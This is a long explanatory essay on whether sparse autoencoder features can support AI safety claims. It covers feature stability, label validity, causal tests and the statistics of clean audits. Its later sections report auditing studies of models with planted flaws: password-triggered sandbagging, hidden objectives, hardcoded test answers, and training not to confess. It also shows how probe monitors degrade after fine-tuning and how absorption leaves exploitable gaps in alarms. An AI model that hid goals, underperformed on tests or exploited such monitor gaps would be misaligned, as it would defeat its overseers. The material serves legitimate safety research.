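Suppose that activations are sparse sums of some true set of features, plus noise. The features are identifiable if training recovers them, apart from their order and scale. Barez and colleagues describe identifiability as a persistent problem for SAEs, because several dictionaries may explain the same activations equally well.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Its features were $(1, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Reversing all three gives a second dictionary: $(-1, 0)$, $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Either dictionary can produce any point in the plane from at most two features with positive strengths. For the activation $(3, 0.5)$,

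$$3.375\,(1, 0) + 0.625\,(-0.6, 0.8) = 2.8125\,(0.6, 0.8) + 2.1875\,(0.6, -0.8).$$

The two dictionaries cover the same plane, but the highest similarity between a feature in the first and a feature in the second is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.7 they have no features in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that something similar causes much of the instability in real SAEs. They generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of these pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they covered in one run fit the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable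 feature arises this way.

There are conditions under which only one dictionary fits. *Position* uses the spark condition, which holds if two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation. If two dictionaries of $n$ features both meet this condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

activations perfectly, they must contain the same features. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with $k = 64$, this number is about $10^{363}$. Much less data may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 known features and $k = 3$, the formula requires 940,800 activations, but TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000. However, those SAEs had the correct dictionary size and the correct $k$. Nobody knows either number for a language model, and real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

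Dictionary size affects which features an SAE learns. A small SAE may have one feature for the word "bank", while a larger one may split it into "investment bank" and "river bank", or into several features that respond to the word in any context. Barez and colleagues call this feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features, as one might expect if there are more ways to split concepts than features available.

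Even if a single best dictionary exists, training may not find it. The SAE's loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and different starting weights can lead to different optima. Longer training makes features more stable only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

The method used to keep the code sparse also matters, as their results for GPT-2 show:

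| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately.

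*Position* views TopK SAEs more favourably, partly because they recovered known features better than ReLU SAEs did in the artificial test. It also reports an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on a language model. Many features can be unstable even when the average is that high. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70M runs, the average best match was 0.79, yet over a third of the features failed the stability test at $k = 64$.

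### Attempts to make features stable

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights (weight regularisation). Among the features that survived training, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features did not survive. With 40 features active per token, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they haven't yet tested this. A company making an absence claim would also have to explain why none of the lost features mattered.

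Developers can also restrict the directions an SAE learns. Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) tie features to representative points in the data. *Position* cautions that this may limit what the dictionary can represent.

An SAE can be restricted so heavily that its stability becomes meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze an SAE's decoder at random directions and trained only the rest. Anyone who uses the same random numbers will get exactly the same decoder, although its directions contain no information about the model. This SAE explained only 27% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained one. But its best single feature for detecting a given concept was right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the fully trained SAE.

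A company could instead report subspaces, which recur more reliably than single features, but their size is a problem. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so runs would agree to some extent even by chance. Nobody could usefully label a subspace that large as one concept. A subspace of two or three dimensions could be more practical, if someone showed that it tracked a dangerous request.

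The most promising approach so far is to keep only the features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of normal size from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and scored competitively on standard tests. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

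To support a claim that something is absent from the model, the company should search all the extracted features, including those that appeared only once, because one of the unstable features might be the one for the secret phrase. It can use the stable features for claims about what the model typically does.

### Whether a fixed dictionary needs to be stable

An alarm built on one frozen SAE can still work even if retraining the SAE with a different seed would produce different features. If the company shares the SAE's parameters, a second team can repeat the tests of the alarm without retraining anything.

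The same reasoning applies to some reliance claims. If changing one direction in the activations changes the assistant's refusals, that is a fact about the assistant, whichever run the direction came from. Differences between runs become a problem when the company also claims that this feature is the unit in which the model represents danger. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that they are the features the model truly uses.

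If the company chose its fixed dictionary by training 20 sparse autoencoders and keeping the one whose alarm did best on the test requests, the measured detection rate will probably be too high. The safety case should report the number of training runs and measure the alarm's performance on requests that weren't used to choose the dictionary.

Stability helps expose one kind of false finding. SAEs can produce features with plausible descriptions even when trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and found that the descriptions could still score well, but few features reappeared across seeds.

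But a stable feature can still be wrong. If every run uses the same unrepresentative text, they may all learn the same misleading feature. A feature that reappears reliably can also have a label that is too broad, or miss cases because a more specific feature has absorbed them. Lim and colleagues note that their matched features respond to the same inputs, but this doesn't show that the features have the same effect on the model.

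### What happens when the model changes

Companies change their models after release. They quantise them (store the parameters with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run), prune them (remove some parameters) and fine-tune them on new examples. After each change, the company has to check whether the old feature dictionary still fits the changed model.

An SAE can still work fairly well after the model it was trained on is compressed. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), researchers removed half of the parameters of Gemma 3 1B and applied the SAE that Google had trained on the original model. With a careful pruning method called Wanda, the variance the SAE did not explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest parameters instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

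Fine-tuning can disturb the features considerably even when the activations seem almost unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports results for copies of Gemma 3 1B trained on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples for each. The average similarity between activations before and after training stayed at or above 0.96. But when Chopra passed both sets of activations through the original SAE, the similarity between the feature strengths fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Training on refusals of harmful requests lowered it to 0.71.

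If a new activation has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, its component at right angles to the original has 28% of its length, which is enough to push many features above or below their thresholds. The same caution applies to *SAE-FD* (2026), in which a frozen SAE for Vicuna-7B kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 through eight rounds of fine-tuning. The SAE could still reconstruct the activations, but it may have used different features to do so.

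Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, seems to change features less than training on example answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models after each kind of training and found that training on example answers created many new features and eliminated others, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained one SAE per layer on activations from several stages of training for mathematics. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected a few late-layer features for answer format. Training that rewards refusals might have different effects.

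The most direct evidence on alarms comes from probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then tested the frozen probes after 12 kinds of model update, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and seed. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the fine-tuning method.

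Even a small fall in AUROC can matter for an alarm that has to avoid false positives. Across all updates, the median fall for the harmfulness probes was only 0.024. But with the false-positive rate held at 1%, the median share of harmful prompts the probes caught fell by 10 percentage points.

The probes' vulnerability also depended on what they detected. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for private information but 8% for refusals. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), however, found clear losses after refusal training, including a drop of 8.1 points in one model after 256 examples. A probe may therefore degrade even if a similar one held up in another study.

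The information usually remains in the model after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction without erasing it. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases without new labels. Duan still recommends checking every monitor by default after fine-tuning.

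Like a probe, an SAE feature reads a fixed direction, so realignment might repair an alarm built on such a feature. But realignment would not add features to the old dictionary for concepts that fine-tuning had introduced, so the company would have to extract features again before claiming that the updated assistant had no secret phrase.

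## Whether a feature means what its label says and affects the output

Even when a feature is stable, people who call it "interpretable" often don't say whether they have checked its label or its effect on the output. These need separate tests. A label is valid if the feature is active when, and only when, the concept it names is present. A feature is causally relevant if changing it changes the output as the explanation predicts.

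### How features get their labels

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so language models write nearly all the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they share. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then reads the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Ordinary trained SAEs averaged about 0.90.

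This way of scoring is called detection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two others. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. In simulation, the original method, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token, which takes much more compute. None of these methods can compare a label with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct label for a feature. *DECODE* (2026) points out that errors may come from the SAE, the model that writes the labels or the score itself.

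Looking only at the passages that activate a feature most strongly hides two kinds of error. The feature may respond more weakly to unrelated text, which causes false alarms. It may also miss passages that fit the label, and these never appear in a list of passages that activate it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. One feature's label described web development instructions, but texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

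Labels that matter for safety can also fail to predict when a feature activates. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that Gemma Scope features labeled as related to deception and lying stayed inactive on obvious examples of strategic lying.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose the company tests a feature labelled "chemical weapons" on 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are about chemical weapons. The counts are invented.

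| | About chemical weapons | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 |
| Feature inactive | 40 | 9,880 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{60+20} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{60}{60+40} = 60\%.$$

The interpretability score barely changes when the feature misses more relevant conversations. Of 50 passages that activate the feature, an average of 37.5 fit the label, and a judge that recognises chemical weapons perfectly gets those right. Of 50 random passages that do not activate it, only about 0.2 are about chemical weapons, so the judge gets the other 49.8 right and the score is 87.3%. If the feature were active on only 6 of the 100 relevant conversations and had 2 false alarms, recall would fall from 60%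 to 6%, but precision would still be 75% and the score would be 87.0%.

Broad labels benefit most from this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts a similar criticism of simulation scoring from 2024, that a broad explanation can score well even when it is inaccurate. (That literature measures the explanation instead of the feature, so it swaps the words "precision" and "recall".)

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If ten in 10 million conversations are about chemical weapons, the feature catches six of them and produces about 20,000 false alarms. Its precision is then 0.03%, although the feature has not changed. A safety case should therefore report precision at the concept's expected frequency in deployment.

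Even features that score well for interpretability fail to activate on relevant text often enough to matter. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested features on passages that a language model wrote to resemble text that activates them. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of these passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. The passages were fair tests, because human annotators who checked 62 of those that failed to activate a feature rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages. But the study excluded nearly four fifths of the features it sampled, including the rarest, for which the researchers could not find 15 activating passages in two million tokens.

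### Splitting and absorption

Some misses result directly from how an SAE is trained. Feature splitting, described earlier, is the milder cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the company finds and monitors both features.

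Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one concept always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is $s + w$.

1. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept rebuilds this with two strengths of 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$.
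2. An SAE can instead learn a single feature along $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$. With a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ it rebuilds the activation just as exactly, at a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$.
3. If the "starts with S" feature were also active, the reconstruction would contain $s$ twice. Training therefore teaches the encoder to keep that feature silent on "short".

The result is a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but in fact means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

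In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could detect its first letter in the model's activations. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as feature 6510's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" signal. Switching off feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction.

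Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and their measure probably underestimates it. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally raised interpretability scores but made absorption worse. Absorption worsened only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. A company that chooses its dictionary by interpretability score may therefore choose one with more absorption.

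An alarm that relies on a feature affected by absorption will miss some instances of the concept it is supposed to detect. Suppose the dictionary has a general feature for nerve agents and a specific feature for sarin that has absorbed the general one. The general feature might catch 95% of test requests but miss every one that names sarin. Its label would not reveal this gap, and a user who discovered it could exploit it every time. The company could add the sarin feature to the alarm, but it would first have to know about the absorption.

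### Good scores without learned features

Researchers can check whether an interpretability score depends on anything a model has learned by computing it for an untrained network. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to nearly chance in a control that gave each token a new random encoding at each occurrence, so that features could not even follow particular words.

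SAEs may find interpretable features in random networks because any one word is rare in text and a random network still gives it a recognisable activation, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. This did not happen in random models, and the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

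*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and they matched ordinary ones on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak. However, a similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. When the decoders were completely frozen, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. About 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability with frozen encoders.

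The critics conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and they want every evaluation to include random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs. In defense of SAEs, Heap and colleagues concede that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. They also cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and in their own experiments this gap was clearer in the smallest models.

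A feature in a random network can have a valid label. If it is active only on the word "sarin", then "the word sarin" is the right description. But the controls show that we can't infer from the score that the model has learned a concept such as harmful intent.

### Features that follow words

Researchers often look for a feature that represents an abstract concept by comparing text with and without that concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

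For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either passages without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. No feature met the study's strict criteria for tracking reasoning itself, which require a feature to stay active under any paraphrase that preserves the logic.

The size penalty biases SAEs toward features that detect words. Suppose an activation contains a cue word with strength 1 and a reasoning component also of length 1. The same argument can take many forms, so the reasoning component is spread over 100 directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and features at right angles, the penalty sets every strength below 0.3 to zero. The cue word keeps a strength of 0.7, while almost all of the reasoning component is lost. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this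 but use it as motivation for their tests, since real SAEs are more complicated.

The company faces the same risk with a feature for harmful intent. Requests to make a nerve agent tend to contain words like "sarin" and "precursor", so a feature that responds to those words would separate these requests from ordinary ones very well.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change the feature while the model runs. In ablation, they set it to zero and leave everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the output changes, it depended on the feature for that input. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or another feature may also represent it.

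One test in SAEBench uses ablation to check whether a few features capture a whole concept. The researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender reveals the profession, so it learns to use cues for both. They then ablate the features most closely linked to gender, typically 20, and measure whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. For most types of SAE, larger dictionaries did worse. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and absorption had spread gender over more features. They consider ablation a stricter test than steering, because steering a few features can change behaviour even when many others also represent the concept.

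Activation patching can copy a whole activation between runs or only part of it. Copying the whole activation transfers only what the network computed at that point. Copying a part can create a combination that neither input produced, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed. Consider an activation with two numbers. The first follows the purpose of the request, but later layers ignore it. The second can trigger a refusal but is zero for both inputs. The harmful request gives $(1, 0)$ and the harmless one $(0, 0)$. If researchers patch along the direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the harmless run becomes

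$$(0,0) + \left[(1,0)\cdot d\right] d = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

The second number is now 0.5, so the model may refuse. The researchers might conclude that $d$ represents purpose and controls refusals, although the model never uses purpose. Copying the whole activation would have left the second number at zero.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching parts of an activation at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the second number by $-0.5$, which cancels the effect of $d$. On one benchmark, patching along directions trained to change the output typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation.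 Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the directions were trained to reproduce the effect the network itself produces. A company that reports a patching result should also report the effect of patching the whole activation.

Steering holds a feature at a chosen strength, often a high one, while the model writes. It can show that a feature's direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses the feature, because the chosen strength may never occur in ordinary use and the intervention may act through pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate. Steering can also produce the expected effect when the feature's label is wrong. Ma and colleagues note that strengthening a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change the style of its answer, which might look like more reasoning.

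A feature that activates on a concept may also fail to make the model express it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature an input score for how well its activations match a set of words, and an output score for how strongly it makes the model write those words. Features with a high output score steered the model well, while those with only a high input score were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

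### Benchmark results for labels and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts, using 500 feature labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, a language model wrote passages that contained each concept, along with harder negative examples that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the Gemma models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered them towards the concept. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

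| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE feature using labelled examples of the concept, instead of the feature's own label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that the dictionaries often contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the label was attached to a different one. However, better detection did not improve steering. Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering.

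Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as a light form of fine-tuning that had scored around 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. A random sample of Neuronpedia's features and labels did about as badly as SAEs had in AxBench.

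Better labels don't account for all of the gain, since the selected features also steered better than random ones under their old Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen screened features for their likely effect on the output, but omitting this step made only a modest difference. This is encouraging because it suggests that features with well-matched labels often have a causal effect on the output. But Jørgensen and Hansen considered only tags that occurred at least 50 times, and the 50 best matches are weak evidence about typical or rare features.

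Later benchmarks also combine the two kinds of test. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) repeated AxBench's tests on ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, and the SAE features almost never produced text that was both coherent and about the concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an AI agent has to find the one feature among 131,072 that best represents a concept. The benchmark then tests the chosen feature on passages that contain the concept, passages easily mistaken for these, and unrelated passages. It also tests the feature by steering with it.

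### What this means for a reliance claim

Suppose a feature accurately tracks the purpose of a request, however the user words it, but ablating the feature changes no refusals. This result doesn't support the claim that refusals depend on purpose, but it doesn't refute it either, because another feature that tracks purpose may still cause the refusals. The company could test the claim further by ablating at once all the features that track purpose, or by patching whole activations between requests that differ only in purpose.

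A feature with a real effect and a false label is more likely to mislead a reviewer, because it passes the causal test. Suppose the label is "intent to make a nerve agent". The company runs 100 prompts of each of four kinds, with these invented results:

| Prompts | Feature active | Refused | Refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose, names sarin | 96 | 98 | 41 |
| Harmful purpose, no agent named | 5 | 62 | 61 |
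| Harmless purpose, names sarin | 94 | 57 | 6 |
| Harmless purpose, no agent named | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The middle rows show that the feature follows the word "sarin", and that the word alone makes the assistant refuse many harmless questions, such as a history student's. Ablating the feature cuts refusals by more than half, which is evidence against the company's claim because it shows that refusals depend partly on whether the word appears. If the company had tested only the top and bottom rows, this result and the feature's almost perfect separation of the two groups would have seemed to support its claim.

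## What it shows when a search of the internals finds no problem

The company can check a feature's label, or switch the feature off, only after it has found the feature. If it searches for a secret phrase that unlocks help with nerve agents and finds nothing, as it hopes, it has no feature to test. The strength of this result as evidence that the model has no such phrase depends on how often the same search would miss the phrase in a model that had one.

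### The arithmetic of a clean result

Sensitivity is the probability that a method reports a problem when the problem is there. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a problem when there is none. (Recall, used earlier to judge a single feature, is the same idea as sensitivity, but it counted conversations, and here the unit is a whole model.) A reviewer also needs a prior, the probability of a hidden flaw before anyone searched. With prior $p$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that a model has a flaw despite a clean result is

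$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability of a hidden flaw is 10% and the search's false-alarm rate is 5%. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden flaw and 900 are sound. A search with a sensitivity of 80% clears 20 of the flawed models and 855 of the sound ones, so 20 of the 875 cleared models, or 2.3%, have a flaw. If the sensitivity is 30%, the search clears 70 flawed models, and 7.6% of the cleared models have a flaw. A company using the weaker search would learn very little from a clean result, since it lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 7.6%.

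The weaker search is more informative when it reports a problem than when it finds none. It flags 30 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has a 40% chance of being flawed, up from 10% before the search.

Reviewers will disagree about the prior, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. They can still agree on how much a clean result should change the odds of a flaw, because it multiplies them by $(1-s)/(1-f)$ whatever the prior. This factor is 0.21 for the stronger search and 0.74 for the weaker one.

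Estimates of sensitivity come from trials on models known to have a flaw. A perfect record in a few trials proves little, as with the three model organisms in Anthropic's sketch. Even with zero misses in 20 trials, the miss rate could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. At that miss rate, a clean result would leave a 1.6% chance of a flaw. The table shows how many trials, all without a miss, a company would need to support a lower figure, with the same prior and false-alarm rate.

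| Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Sensitivity needed | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82.6% | 16 |
| 1% | 91.4% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 99.1% | 349 |

### Coverage

People searching an SAE's features can find a mechanism only if the dictionary contains some trace of it. Coverage is the share of safety-relevant internal activity that the dictionary captures. If the dictionary captures a given flaw with probability $c$, and the searchers recognise a captured flaw with probability $r$, the search's sensitivity is $c \times r$, ignoring lucky guesses. With 50% coverage and a 60% recognition rate, the sensitivity is 30%, the same as that of the weaker search.

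Nobody has measured coverage for a large model, because that would require a complete list of what the model represents. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that rough estimate, the dictionary would have held about 3% of the model's concepts. If a flaw involved one concept, equally likely to be any of the billion, a perfect search of the dictionary that found nothing would lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 9.7%.

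This model is crude. A flaw that involved ten concepts, each with a 3% chance of being in the dictionary, would leave at least one trace about 26% of the time. But an SAE is unlikely to have learned a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

### Auditing games

To estimate sensitivity, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a known flaw in a test model and ask other people to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting faults in the way training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors identified the objective. Amodei, who seems to be describing the same game, writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

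Three of the four teams succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four examined the same flaw, so the game gives almost no information about other flaws. It also could not measure false alarms, because it included no sound models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that did include benign models. The auditors had to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. Another team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three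 benign models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

In the first phase, the auditors flagged benign models more often than sandbagging ones, so a clean verdict from them would not have been reassuring. The probes detected one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also triggered them. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that ten models, counting an earlier practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

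People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that such agents found hidden goals in test models. Anthropic also used them to help audit Claude 4.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models mentioned earlier, makes larger experiments possible. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents describing a fictional model that had it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a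 stronger method, which gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The most successful tools prompted the model without examining its internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, then had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or complete an answer with fixed opening words.

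| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a fixed opening, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped a great deal in one case. Some models argued against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. One version of these models was trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On that version, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose active features pointed it towards AI governance. With either of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour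 in 15 of 16 runs.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that measured sensitivity only on the first kind of model would get more than twice the figure it would get on the second, and nobody knows which kind a model with a real flaw would resemble more closely.

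Some failures happened after the search had turned up evidence. On the models that hardcode answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoding. In terms of the earlier formula, the dictionary had captured something relevant, but recognition failed. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may fail this way less often. The agent here was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones now exist.

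A reviewer can't put 58% directly into the formula for a clean result. The agent made ten guesses about every model, so it never reported one as free of flaws, and all 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment provides no false-alarm rate. The effective sample is also smaller than the 896 runs per tool, because those runs covered only 14 kinds of flaw and success varied widely among them. With chat alone, the agent identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but one that defers to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

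### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

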